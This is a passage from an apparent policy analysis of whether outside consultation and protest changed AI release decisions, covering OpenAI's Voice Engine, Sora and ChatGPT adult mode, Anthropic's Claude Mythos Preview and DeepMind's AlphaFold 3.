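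The investigators used existing audio of a Consumer Reports employee. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reports that ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo let them clone the voice after they ticked a box, or made a similar declaration, that they had the legal right to do so. Descript made them record a statement of consent, but Consumer Reports found this easy to get around. Resemble AI's protection was also somewhat better than that of the first four companies, but it wasn't reliable. By 2026 Google was also offering voice replication to developers, as its *Voice replication* describes.

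So for at least part of the time that OpenAI was holding back Voice Engine, a person could clone a stranger's voice elsewhere by ticking a box. Holding the model back kept it out of such schemes, but could do little to protect a parent from a call in their child's cloned voice, because the caller had other tools. A wider release might have made cloning cheaper, better or easier to find. If so, holding the model back prevented some fraud, but nobody has measured this.

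The same problem limits the consent recording. In principle, a criminal could clone a voice with another company's product and have the clone read out OpenAI's statement, but someone who already had a clone would seldom need to. OpenAI's rule usefully makes its own service a poor choice for fraud, but criminals can still clone a victim's voice through any company that is less careful.

Competitors had shown more restraint when OpenAI held back GPT-2. In August 2019 OpenAI knew of more than five groups that had replicated the model, and Nvidia had trained a version more than five times the size. Yet OpenAI reported that nobody had publicly released a model as large as the full GPT-2. The start-up AI21 Labs published only a smaller version of its text generator, and Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI had adopted staged releases of their own. Some of the organisations best able to undo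 OpenAI's decision thus followed it for at least a few months. A year after OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, four of the six voice-cloning companies had made no comparable choice.

Without the feedback from outsiders, OpenAI would probably have let in up to 90 more developers, all of whom would have had to apply. The evidence does not show that the consultation caused the whole delay from March 2024 to December 2025. OpenAI had not planned to open voice cloning to everyone in spring 2024, and no document connects the outsiders' advice early that year with the decisions to keep GPT-4o to preset voices or to wait until the end of 2025. The consultation plausibly changed who could use Voice Engine in 2024, but it made far less difference to who could clone a voice.

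### Claude Mythos Preview: access without a vote

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model skilled at hacking, to the organisations in Project Glasswing, which used it to secure their software. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

From outside, this looks much like the history of Voice Engine, where a small group of partners had access first and a wider release with conditions came later. The organisations in Project Glasswing could learn what Mythos Preview was able to do, but their access does not show that Anthropic asked them who else should have the model, or that it chose the June date or the safeguards because of their answers. Anthropic's own tests could have led to the same decisions.

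Researchers left out of the project had no evident say. They also had no access to the model, so they could not test it to judge whether Anthropic's caution was justified.

The briefing on 100 developers revealed an earlier plan for Voice Engine that outsiders changed, but the dates and list of participants for Project Glasswing reveal no such plan. On those facts, Project Glasswing was a programme of selective access, and there is no basis for calling it a consultation that changed the release.

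## AlphaFold 3: consulted experts and protesting scientists

Google DeepMind consulted more than 50 outside experts while it developed AlphaFold, its series of models that predict the shapes of molecules. But the clearest change to the 2024 release of AlphaFold 3 came after biologists complained that they could not check the model's results or build on them.

### What the model predicts

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it can do. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including many drugs. It starts with atoms in random positions and moves them step by step towards a likely structure, much as Voice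 Engine turns noise into speech.

In the developers' own tests, AlphaFold 3 correctly predicted 76% of interactions between proteins and small molecules, compared with 52% for the best earlier software, as Kahn reported in *Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs reveal AI able to predict large swathes* (2024). But because the model builds structures out of noise, it can also invent them. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) report in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* that it tends to give neat shapes to parts of proteins that have none. They greatly reduced this by adding an older model's predictions, which showed such parts as loose loops, to the training data. AlphaFold 3 also attaches confidence scores to its predictions. Outside biologists wanted to test all this for themselves.

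The scientists were used to being able to experiment with AlphaFold. Anyone could download AlphaFold 2's code and weights, and researchers soon found that by changing its input they could predict how proteins interact, which DeepMind had not designed it to do. Mohammed AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University helped build OpenFold, a trainable copy, to study how the system learns. AlQuraishi told GEN, a biotechnology magazine, that OpenFold could predict the rough geometry of flat sheets even when researchers trained it only on proteins made of spirals. Experiments like this require a model that researchers can inspect and retrain.

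### The advice on biosecurity

DeepMind published its account of the consultation on 8 May 2024, the day it announced AlphaFold 3. Griffin, Howard and colleagues write in *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* that the company began to consider the subject in 2020. Over the following years it asked experts in fields from DNA synthesis to virology and national security about the possible benefits and risks of AlphaFold. Its staff and outside experts assessed the ethics and safety of AlphaFold 3. An internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the assessment and gave further feedback on the release.

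The main fear about AI models in biology was that someone might use one to make a virus or toxin more harmful. DeepMind argued that AlphaFold 3 predicts structures and does not design new proteins. It compared the model with tools and data that were already available, including other prediction tools and a public databank that includes viral structures. It concluded that AlphaFold 3 did not materially increase the risk and could be "safely released".

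DeepMind blocked a small number of viral protein sequences. It described this as a trial of screening methods that more powerful models might need later, and invited feedback. Others in the field had already proposed screening users' requests, so the idea could have come from the experts, but Griffin and colleagues do not credit them with it. Their account gives DeepMind's conclusions but not the experts' individual recommendations, so it does not show whether any of them wanted a narrower or wider release.

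### Ten predictions a day

DeepMind considered the model safe but released it narrowly. Scientists could use it only through a website, AlphaFold Server, for non-commercial work and for at most ten predictions a day. They had to pick small molecules from a list of common ones, such as ATP, which carries energy in cells. A chemist could not use the server to predict whether a new compound was likely to bind to a protein. The journal Nature did not require the model's code and published the paper with pseudocode, a description of the algorithms that programmers would have to turn into working software.

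DeepMind gave a commercial reason for the limits. Its sister company Isomorphic Labs was using AlphaFold 3 to look for drugs and had partnerships with Eli Lilly and Novartis. Pushmeet Kohli, a vice president of research at DeepMind, told Nature that the company wanted scientists to have access without "compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery" (quoted in The Decoder, *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use*, 2024). The ban on predictions for new compounds fits this explanation well, since a rival drug company would want those most.

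In Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, Nature's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, said that the journal weighs many factors when it decides whether authors may withhold code, including "the potential implications for biosecurity". She was describing general policy and did not say that DeepMind had asked for an exception on those grounds.

Johnson (2024), a doctoral student in computer science, pointed out in *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source* that DeepMind had never explicitly given biosecurity as its reason for limiting access. DeepMind had been open about such concerns in 2023, when it published the code for AlphaMissense, a model that helps explain rare genetic diseases, but withheld parts of the model to prevent unsafe uses.

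Biosecurity is also an unlikely reason for most of the limits. If, as DeepMind concluded, AlphaFold 3 added no material risk beyond that of existing tools, the company had little safety reason to limit scientists to ten predictions a day. That conclusion did not show whether the weights would be safe to share, however, because DeepMind had assessed a release in which it ran the model itself and could block sequences.

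### The letter to Nature

Stephanie Wankowicz, a computational biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told GEN that scientists were exchanging emails about the missing code within an hour of publication. She and nine others wrote an open letter to Nature's editors. In *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues argued that science depends on people being able to evaluate, use and build on each other's work. Limited to ten predictions a day, they could neither verify the AlphaFold 3 paper's broad claims nor apply the model on a large scale. They could not test its predictions for new drug-like molecules at all, which were among the paper's central claims.

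The protesting scientists considered the pseudocode a poor substitute for the code because turning it into a working program would take months, and the server's limits would make it hard to confirm that the copy performed as well as the original. They accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but they objected to a company using a journal's authority to promote results that nobody else could reproduce.

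One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia, had reviewed the paper for Nature. Dunbrack repeatedly asked for the code, without success, and told the editors that publishing without it would be a mistake. They published the paper without letting Dunbrack review the revised version.

Some readers thought the complaint was ungrateful. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article calculated that a dozen students, each using the free server 20 times a day, could produce 7,000 structures a month. That would have eased the shortage of predictions, but it would not have provided any for the molecules DeepMind had excluded.

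On 13 May, five days after publication, Kohli announced on X that DeepMind was doubling the daily limit to 20 and working on releasing the model, including the weights, for academic use within six months. By then, more than 500 people had signed the letter, which its authors formally submitted to Nature the next day. By the end of May, it had more than 1,000 signatures.

Johnson warned that a post on X did not bind the company. But DeepMind published the code on 11 November 2024, two days before its deadline, and let universities, non-profit organisations, journalists and government bodies apply to use the weights for non-commercial purposes. Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, the page that accompanies the code, says the company grants access at its "sole discretion" and aims to reply within two or three business days. On 27 November, Abramson and colleagues published an *Addendum* to their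 paper (2024) telling Nature's readers where to find the code.

### How much the protest changed

The table compares the scientists' complaints with what they got.

| Complaint in the letter | What DeepMind provided by November 2024 |
|---|---|
| Reviewers and readers had no code | Code for running the model, six months after publication |
| Ten predictions a day were too few | Twenty a day on the server; no daily limit for those running their own copy |
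| Nobody could test new drug-like molecules | Non-commercial users could do so with the weights |
| Pseudocode would take months to turn into software | Working software, but no code for training the model |

There is evidence that DeepMind had not planned a staged release when it launched the server in May, although it released the weights in November. Tom Goddard (2024), who works on the molecular viewing program ChimeraX, asked a contact at DeepMind whether the company would provide the code or a service that other programs could use. The contact replied that there were no plans to do so at that time. Goddard told ChimeraX users this on 13 May, apparently before seeing Kohli's announcement, so his account was not influenced by hindsight.

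This remark comes second hand from one employee, who may not have known every plan. Still, Kohli had defended the restrictions to Nature's reporters a few days earlier. If the company had already decided to release the weights to academics, that would have been a good time to mention it.

In his post, Kohli expressed delight at "the excitement & results from the community" but did not credit the letter. OpenAI said that feedback had made it scale back Voice Engine, but did not reveal what anyone had asked for. The evidence of influence is stronger for AlphaFold 3, because the complaints are public and the promise addressed several of them within days. The protest very probably caused the promise, or at least brought it forward.

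Nature's policies are a less likely cause. The journal required authors to make code promptly available, but its editors could grant exceptions and had done so here. On 22 May, Nature defended the decision in an editorial, arguing that most of the world's research is privately funded and that journals should work with companies so that companies submit their findings for peer review. It said it would update the paper when the code came out. The editors may have pressed DeepMind in private once the protest began, but they did not publicly require it to change course.

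Competition may have made it easier for DeepMind to concede. Another team had recently published RoseTTAFold All-Atom, which covers a similarly wide range of molecules, though AlphaFold 3 was far more accurate at predicting how small molecules bind to proteins. AlQuraishi's group soon began rebuilding AlphaFold 3 from the pseudocode. DeepMind could therefore expect academics to have a substitute eventually, whatever it did. But no equivalent existed on 13 May, so competition does not explain why the company made its promise that day.

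Isomorphic's commercial interests explain the limits of the concession. The letter's signatories included employees of the drug companies GSK and Astex, but the November terms excluded commercial organisations. Academics could now test the paper's claims about drug-like molecules, while Isomorphic's competitors still could not use the weights to develop drugs.

The experts' advice had a less visible effect, and no known feature of the release can be traced to it, except perhaps the blocked viral sequences. DeepMind had asked the experts about benefits and risks, whereas the protesters were complaining about access. Because DeepMind could not recall the weights if they later proved dangerous, the experts may have made it easier to promise them so quickly.

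Dunbrack's experience suggests that public pressure mattered more than expertise. As a reviewer, he had privately asked for the code without success. After he and nine colleagues made a similar complaint in public, which hundreds of others signed, DeepMind promised within days to release the model. Many of the signatories also belonged to an affected group, because the terms of access determined what research they could do.

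### Open copies and closed successors

DeepMind has relaxed some of the terms since 2024. The server allowed 30 predictions a day by July 2025, according to *A structural and functional bioinformatics study of QTY-designed retinylidene proteins*. The code first came with a non-commercial licence, but by June 2026 DeepMind had moved it to Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use. The weights are still for non-commercial use only, which limits how much the new licence helps drug companies.

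Those companies now have alternatives. In October 2025 AlQuraishi's laboratory and its partners released a preview of OpenFold3, which aims to reproduce AlphaFold 3 exactly. Drug Discovery Online (2025) reported that it is free for businesses as well as academics. Five drug companies had already agreed to train it on their private data without revealing their secrets, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. The pseudocode that the protesters found inadequate had given AlQuraishi's group a starting point, but the preview took about 17 months. DeepMind had released working software to academics almost a year earlier, as it had promised.

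Another open model, Boltz-2 from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, can also predict how strongly a possible drug will bind to a protein. By February 2026, models of this kind had come close to matching AlphaFold 3's performance, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*.

DeepMind has continued to treat academic and commercial users differently in some of its later work. Google's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use*, which cover a DeepMind model for studying DNA, forbid use on behalf of a commercial organisation. In August 2026, Randolph reported in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that DeepMind had disbanded the team, though the AlphaFold server and database of predictions remained available.

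Isomorphic gives academics much less. On 10 February 2026 it announced IsoDDE, a drug design system that it says is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of how proteins bind small molecules. The company keeps the system for itself and its partners, and has no plans to reveal how it works. AlQuraishi called it an advance on the scale of an "AlphaFold4", but complained that outsiders knew nothing of the details. In November Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new investment, partly to develop IsoDDE further.

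Scientists who want access to IsoDDE have less leverage than they had in 2024. Isomorphic described the system in its own technical report, so critics cannot accuse a journal of breaking its rules on code. Wankowicz and colleagues had written that the AlphaFold 3 paper's level of disclosure would have been appropriate for an announcement on a company website.

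## Sora: artist testers and copyright holders

OpenAI released its video generator, Sora, in December 2024, after nine months of feedback from artists, some of whom ended up protesting against the programme. The artists can claim credit for a small change to the conditions of that release. OpenAI released Sora 2 in September 2025, after brief and confused talks with the film studios and talent agencies whose characters and clients might appear in the videos. Within days of the release, the studios and agencies obtained a promise of a new copyright policy.

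### Three hundred testers and a leak

Sora turns a written description into a short video. OpenAI announced the model in February 2024 but at first gave access only to safety testers and to selected visual artists, designers and filmmakers, whom it asked how to make Sora more useful for creative work. By December, more than 300 people from over 60 countries had made at least 500,000 requests, according to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024). Many belonged to an affected group, because a video generator might take over some of their work.

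The programme was also good publicity. In March, OpenAI's *Sora* (2024), a page of first impressions, published testers' praise for the model.

On 26 November some of the testers put up a page on Hugging Face that let anyone use Sora. They explained why in an open letter, *Dear Corporate AI Overlords*, signed by 17 named artists and groups, including Elwes and Akten, and by anonymous testers. They complained that hundreds of artists were finding bugs and giving feedback without pay for a company worth $150 billion. OpenAI planned to screen films by a few of them, chosen through a competition, which the protesters considered a poor return for the marketing value OpenAI was getting.

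Testers also needed OpenAI's approval to share any video. The protesters concluded that the company cared more about advertising than criticism and was using them to persuade the world that Sora was good for artists, which they called "art washing". Critics of consultation make a similar charge of "participation-washing".

The protesters did not object to AI in art, and said OpenAI would probably not have invited them if they had. They wanted the company to be more open and "more artist friendly", and called on toolmakers in general to pay artists fairly. They disliked how Sora was "shaping up" for a public release but did not ask for any particular limit on it.

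OpenAI closed the page after three hours, by which time visitors had made 217 videos (Elwes, 2024, *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction*). It also suspended access for all the other artists. It could do this because the protesters had shared access to the model, not its weights (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*).

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that participation was voluntary, with "no obligation to provide feedback or use the tool", and that hundreds of artists had helped the company decide which features and safeguards to prioritize. The spokesperson added that OpenAI would continue to support artists through grants and events. According to Artnet News' *Artists with early access to A.I. tool release blistering open letter*, testers only had to keep details of Sora's development confidential. None of this contradicts the complaint about pay,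 because volunteers can still do valuable work for nothing. The reply also did not explain the approval rule.

### What the artists changed

OpenAI launched Sora on 9 December, 13 days after the leak. The company offered it to adults with a paid ChatGPT subscription, except in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (OpenAI, *Sora is here*, 2024).

The artists' clearest influence was on the watermark. OpenAI reports that their feedback showed how a visible mark limited their work and informed its decision to let paying users download videos without one. The files still carried hidden metadata identifying Sora as the source. OpenAI's account is believable, since professionals had an obvious reason to ask for this and a safety team did not. But no public plan from before the programme shows that OpenAI had meant to mark every download.

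Removing the watermark helped people who made videos but made it harder for viewers to tell that the videos were AI-generated. Viewers see a watermark immediately, whereas they have to look for metadata. OpenAI describes no comparable effort to ask viewers what they wanted.

OpenAI also learned from the artists that Sora would have to be more flexible than ChatGPT about some sensitive subjects. OpenAI did not name the subjects or list any rules it had relaxed.

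The artists had less influence over the rules on videos of real people. They told OpenAI that they valued being able to start a video from someone's photograph, but the company was worried about deepfakes. At launch, it let only a small group of testers upload pictures of people and said it would watch how they used the feature before offering it more widely.

Another limit, meant to protect artists in general, was that Sora was supposed to rewrite requests for videos in the style of a living artist. OpenAI explained that some creators "may have concerns" about imitation. It did not credit the testers with the idea, and its wording suggests that it was anticipating an objection.

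The protest itself had no obvious effect. The launch announcement and system card do not mention paying testers or dropping the approval rule. The system card does state that taking part in testing was not an endorsement of OpenAI's plans, which is a limited answer to the charge of art washing. The launch gave many more people access, but outside red teamers had been testing the product since September, so OpenAI was probably preparing to release it well before the leak.

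### Characters without permission

Sora 2 could add speech and sound effects to its videos, and it came with a TikTok-like app where users could film themselves and let their friends put them into videos. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* describes some cautious limits at launch, including access by invitation and a ban on uploading realistic pictures of people. OpenAI had worked with internal red teamers to identify new risks.

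Under OpenAI's policy for Sora, recognisable public figures would appear only if they had opted in, but copyrighted characters could appear unless their owners opted out. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company's general approach was to treat likeness and copyright "distinctly", according to Music Business Worldwide's *OpenAI's Sora promises 'unprecedented realism' in AI-generated videos*.

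OpenAI began telling agencies and studios that copyright holders would have to opt out only in the week or so before the launch, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters summarised in *OpenAI's new Sora video generator to require copyright holders to opt out* (Babu, 2025). OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, later told Bloomberg Law that the company had consulted rights holders before and after the release in a "thoughtful, deliberative process" (*OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits*, 2025).

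An agency executive gave a different account to Cho (2025) in *How Sam Altman Played Hollywood*, saying that their agency had heard of the plans secondhand and had to approach OpenAI itself. The executive called the company "purposely misleading" because it had repeatedly promised that clients would have to opt in, but when the agency compared notes with others, they had all heard different things. Some executives believed the opt-in covered both likenesses and intellectual property, and others had heard the opposite. Two people told Lee and Masunaga, in *Hollywood-AI battle heats up, as OpenAI and studios clash over copyrights*, that even actors would have to opt out, which OpenAI denies.

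This was a change from the previous year, when OpenAI had courted the studios. Before Sora 2, it held hardly any meetings except to inform owners "tersely" of the policy, according to Newcomer's *Hollywood Sees OpenAI Turning its Back on the Movies*. By that account, the talks were informing, the third rung of Arnstein's ladder, rather than consultation, the fourth. The owners and agencies gave their opinions anyway. The agency WME, which represents Oprah Winfrey and Michael B. Jordan, told OpenAI that its actions were unacceptable and opted out all its clients.

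Within a day of its launch, the Sora app had videos of SpongeBob SquarePants as a Nazi and Pikachu as a criminal. TheWrap's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Stresses Hollywood's Uneasy Alliance With AI* reported that copyright owners had to make separate requests to OpenAI and could not make a single request covering everything they owned. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who runs the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, said that owners could not feasibly find every use of their material.

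| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late September | OpenAI tells agencies and studios about the opt-out |
| 30 September | OpenAI launches Sora 2 |
| Around the launch | WME opts out all its clients |
| 3 October | Sam Altman promises owners control "similar to the opt-in model" |
| 6 October | The Motion Picture Association demands "immediate and decisive action" |
| Week of 6 October | SAG-AFTRA and the agencies CAA and UTA add public objections |
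| By 17 October | OpenAI pauses depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. |
| 20 October | OpenAI, Bryan Cranston, SAG-AFTRA and the agencies issue a joint statement |

### The promise of 3 October

In *Sora update #1*, Altman announced that copyright holders would soon be able to specify how Sora used their characters, "including not at all". He wrote that many of them were excited about "interactive fan fiction" but wanted this control. He also said OpenAI would try to share revenue with those who allowed their characters to appear.

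Some of the objections came too late to have caused the promise in Altman's post. The Motion Picture Association's *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025), made on behalf of studios including Disney, Netflix and Warner Bros. Discovery, came three days after the post and acknowledged the promise. SAG-AFTRA's public statement also came after the post. These statements may have made OpenAI act on its promise more quickly. The private objections, WME's opt-out and the reaction to the first videos could have prompted the promise itself.

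OpenAI blocked many characters quickly, though not completely. 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2's New Guardrails* reported that eight days after the launch, users were complaining that they could hardly generate anything without getting a violation error. A reporter for TheWrap still made a video with Godzilla dancing in the background. OpenAI had changed the rules and filters around a finished model, which could still draw the characters when a request got past them. Asking owners for permission to show a character did not change how OpenAI had trained Sora, which Creative Bloq's *Did OpenAI really not see the Sora 2 copyright controversy coming* argued was the underlying problem.

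### King and Cranston

OpenAI paused depictions of King after his estate complained. Users had made videos of him that OpenAI itself called "disrespectful." Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After 'Disrespectful' Videos* (2025) reports that OpenAI said there were strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures, but that public figures and their families should ultimately control their likeness. The pause changed the app, which had previously let users put King into videos without his family's permission.

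Other families had been upset too. MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* reported that Zelda Williams, daughter of the actor Robin Williams, begged fans to stop sending her videos of him. She appealed to the people making the videos, while King's estate went to OpenAI, which could block such videos.

Cranston's case was different because OpenAI already had the policy he wanted. Users had been able to generate the actor's voice and face without his consent, and he took the matter to his union. In the joint statement published by SAG-AFTRA (2025), OpenAI expressed regret for these "unintentional generations", and the parties agreed that the company had required an opt-in for voice and likeness from the start. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, so Cranston got better enforcement of an existing rule, but the statement is weak evidence that anyone changed the rule itself. It does show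 that objectors can help after a launch by finding where a company's safeguards fail.

### Lawsuits or evidence from use

The most obvious reason OpenAI treated studios better than its artist testers is that studios can sue. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery had already sued the image generator Midjourney. Disney told OpenAI in a letter that it was "not required to 'opt out'" to keep its rights. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said that OpenAI was exposing itself to "quite a lot of copyright lawsuits", according to CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025). The artists, by contrast, were unpaid volunteers complaining about a programme they had agreed to join. Their strongest leverage was their access to Sora, and they could use that leverage only once.

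OpenAI's other disputes partly support this explanation. Bloomberg Law reports that in 2024 the company withdrew a ChatGPT voice that sounded like Scarlett Johansson after she objected. People also criticised OpenAI in March 2025, when users made many images in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, but Bloomberg Law reports no similar withdrawal. The law can protect an actor's likeness but not an animation style. But OpenAI had chosen to limit imitation of living artists in the first Sora, so not all of its restrictions required the threat of a lawsuit.

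However, the risk of lawsuits does not explain the timing. The studios had the same rights on 29 September as on 3 October, and when OpenAI chose the opt-out, it was already defending several copyright cases and Midjourney's legal troubles were public.

Altman's explanation was that OpenAI had learned from real use. "We of course spent a lot of time discussing this before launch", he wrote, but with a product out, "we can do more than just theorize". He later said that people had responded differently once they saw the videos, and that video had felt more different from still images than they expected. Some things were hard to predict. Users were making far more videos than OpenAI had expected, often for tiny audiences, which is one reason Altman gave for looking for a way to charge for them.

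But OpenAI knew before the launch that users would make videos of famous characters, since it had written the opt-out policy for that. It also knew that owners would want to be asked first, because the agencies had argued with it in September and WME had stated its position very clearly. Altman also had an interest in giving this explanation, because it made the launch sound like a way of learning rather than a gamble with other people's property.

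The two explanations are more convincing together. Before the launch, a copyright owner could only warn OpenAI about videos that might infringe its copyright. Three days after the launch, the owner could collect examples from the most popular free app in Apple's store. Real use probably mattered more because it gave owners evidence for a lawsuit and made the matter urgent than because it showed OpenAI what they thought.

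OpenAI also had a commercial reason to avoid upsetting the studios. Yves Bergquist, who directs a programme on AI in media at the University of Southern California, told TheWrap that doing so was not worth it because AI companies had more to gain from good relations with them. Altman was already offering to share revenue, and OpenAI later agreed to license more than 200 characters from Disney. Studios were unlikely to sell OpenAI permission while it was using their characters without asking. Legal experts told Lee and Masunaga that the copyright owners might be protesting to win licensing deals.

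The legal explanation fits the case of King's estate less well. OpenAI publicly defended the free speech interest in showing King but still gave way, apparently because the videos were embarrassing and the family's complaint was hard to dismiss. Concern for its reputation may have been enough. The artists had also tried to damage OpenAI's reputation, but they were complaining about how it treated its testers, and meeting their complaint would have meant paying them or giving up control over what they showed.

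The evidence that outsiders influenced OpenAI is stronger for Sora 2 than for the first Sora. Reporters described the opt-out before the launch, the agencies and studios are on record demanding consent, and Altman responded in a post within days. The role of consultation remains doubtful, because OpenAI had heard the main objection in private and still launched with the opt-out.

### The end of Sora

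On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would discontinue Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that video generation was using a lot of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it, and that OpenAI wanted to concentrate its staff and chips on fewer products. Downloads of the app had dropped 45% by January. Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that making users' videos cost $15 million a day. Industry sources also said that Sora had fallen behind competing models, according to Field's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator, civil society critiques lack of redress* (2026).

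The Disney deal ended when OpenAI discontinued Sora. Disney had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI as part of the deal, but no money had changed hands. OpenAI closed the app and website on 26 April and set the API to close on 24 September, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*.

None of these reports gives the artists' protest or the studios' objections as a reason for the closure. Blocking famous characters may have made the app less entertaining and driven away some users, but its novelty was also wearing off, and nobody has separated the two effects. Even if the blocks contributed to the closure, the owners had asked for control over their characters, not for OpenAI to stop making videos.

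## ChatGPT's adult mode: a unanimous warning from advisers

On 14 October 2025, two weeks after it launched Sora 2, OpenAI introduced an eight-member Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. Within hours, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for adults. In January 2026, the council reportedly opposed the plan unanimously. OpenAI said it would go ahead, then shelved the feature in March without setting a new date. The advisers had argued for a delay, but by the time they got one, OpenAI had several other reasons to stop.

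### What the council was for

OpenAI wrote in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) that the council's members would "advise us, pose questions and help define" healthy interactions with AI for people of all ages. It planned regular meetings on subjects such as how AI should behave in sensitive situations. It also stated the limit of the members' role: "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".

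Most of the council's members were academics who study technology, behaviour and mental health. *OpenAI unveils "wellness" council; suicide prevention expert not included* criticised the choice of members on the day OpenAI announced them. Nobody had appointed these expert advisers to speak for adults who wanted erotica, teenagers who might get hold of it, or people who had grown attached to the chatbot. Those groups might well have disagreed with one another, so the council's unanimity does not show what any of them wanted. OpenAI surveyed the public about chatbot behaviour separately.

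OpenAI had consulted many of the experts informally before it set up the council. Some of them helped it decide which parental controls to build first for ChatGPT and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. OpenAI credits them with the caring tone of those messages. That is believable, but they were improving a product that OpenAI had already decided to build, whereas with adult mode the experts objected to the product itself.

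### A launch date that kept moving

Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had heavily restricted ChatGPT to protect people with mental health problems, making it less useful and enjoyable for many others, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' Yet Again*. He said the company could now "safely relax the restrictions in most cases" and aimed to offer erotica to verified adults in December. The post gave outsiders a dated plan to compare with later events. Critics including Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation objected. Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan with the age limits on R-rated films (Fortune, 2025).

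The council had met once by then, and OpenAI's account of the meeting does not mention erotica. The Wall Street Journal made the members' January comments public, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarises its report. The members argued that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, and that minors would inevitably find ways around the age checks. One member warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot.

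OpenAI had already told the council that it would go ahead despite their concerns. The advisers were therefore arguing against a decision the company had made, which is harder than influencing one that is still open.

| Date | Launch plan at that point |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | December 2025 |
| January 2026, when the council objected | First quarter of 2026 |
| Early March 2026 | Later, with no date |
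| Mid-March 2026 | Reportedly in about a month |
| 26 March 2026 | On hold indefinitely |

The council gave its warning after the December date had passed, so the warning cannot explain the first delay. Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'* reports that when OpenAI announced the second delay, a spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on work that was "a higher priority for more users", such as making ChatGPT more intelligent and more personal. Later that month, OpenAI told the Journal that it still believed in "treating adults like adults", and Futurism reported that the company hoped to launch in a month or so.

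OpenAI's planned adult mode would have allowed erotic text but no erotic images, audio or video, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. None of these accounts credits the council's advisers with this limit.

### Other reasons to stop

OpenAI's engineers were having trouble building the feature, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The company had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and when engineers used training data that included it, the models also described illegal acts, which were hard to filter out.

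The age checks were also unreliable. OpenAI estimated whether users were adults from how they used ChatGPT. The Journal reported that at one point the system mistook about 12% of minors for adults. At that rate, some 12 million of the roughly 100 million minors who used ChatGPT each week could have opened erotic chats without trying to get around the checks. The Next Web gives an error rate of about 10% for users in general, which may include adults mistaken for minors. Those mistakes would only block adults from erotica, not expose minors to it. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof.

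Lawsuits made mistakes riskier for OpenAI. It faced at least eight alleging that ChatGPT contributed to users' deaths, and in the week it shelved adult mode, it told investors the lawsuits were among the main risks to its business. The US Federal Trade Commission was also investigating how chatbots might harm children and teenagers, according to AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026).

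Some employees doubted that adult mode was compatible with OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity. Others worried about compulsive use and about chatbots replacing real relationships. TechRadar reported that OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy, soon after Beiermeister raised concerns about the plan. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason, which Beiermeister denies.

Altman had suggested that erotica would bring growth and revenue, but some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". The company was also cutting back on side projects. It ended Sora the same week it shelved adult mode, and Reuters' *OpenAI indefinitely pauses plans to release erotic chatbot, FT says* (2026) linked the shelving to a wish to focus on core products.

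### How much the advice counted

OpenAI's advisers unanimously objected to adult mode in January, but the company kept working on it for about two more months and was still planning a launch in March, which suggests that the advice alone was not enough to stop it. The reports do not precisely date the objections from investors and employees, so it is unclear which was new. But OpenAI's wider retreat from side projects did come in late March, and an unfinished feature that investors disliked was easy to cut.

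The advice may still have contributed to OpenAI's decision to shelve the plan. OpenAI said it first wanted long-term research on "sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments", and the council's first objection had been about emotional dependence. This match is only weak evidence of influence, because employees had raised similar concerns and OpenAI was being sued over users who had become attached to ChatGPT.

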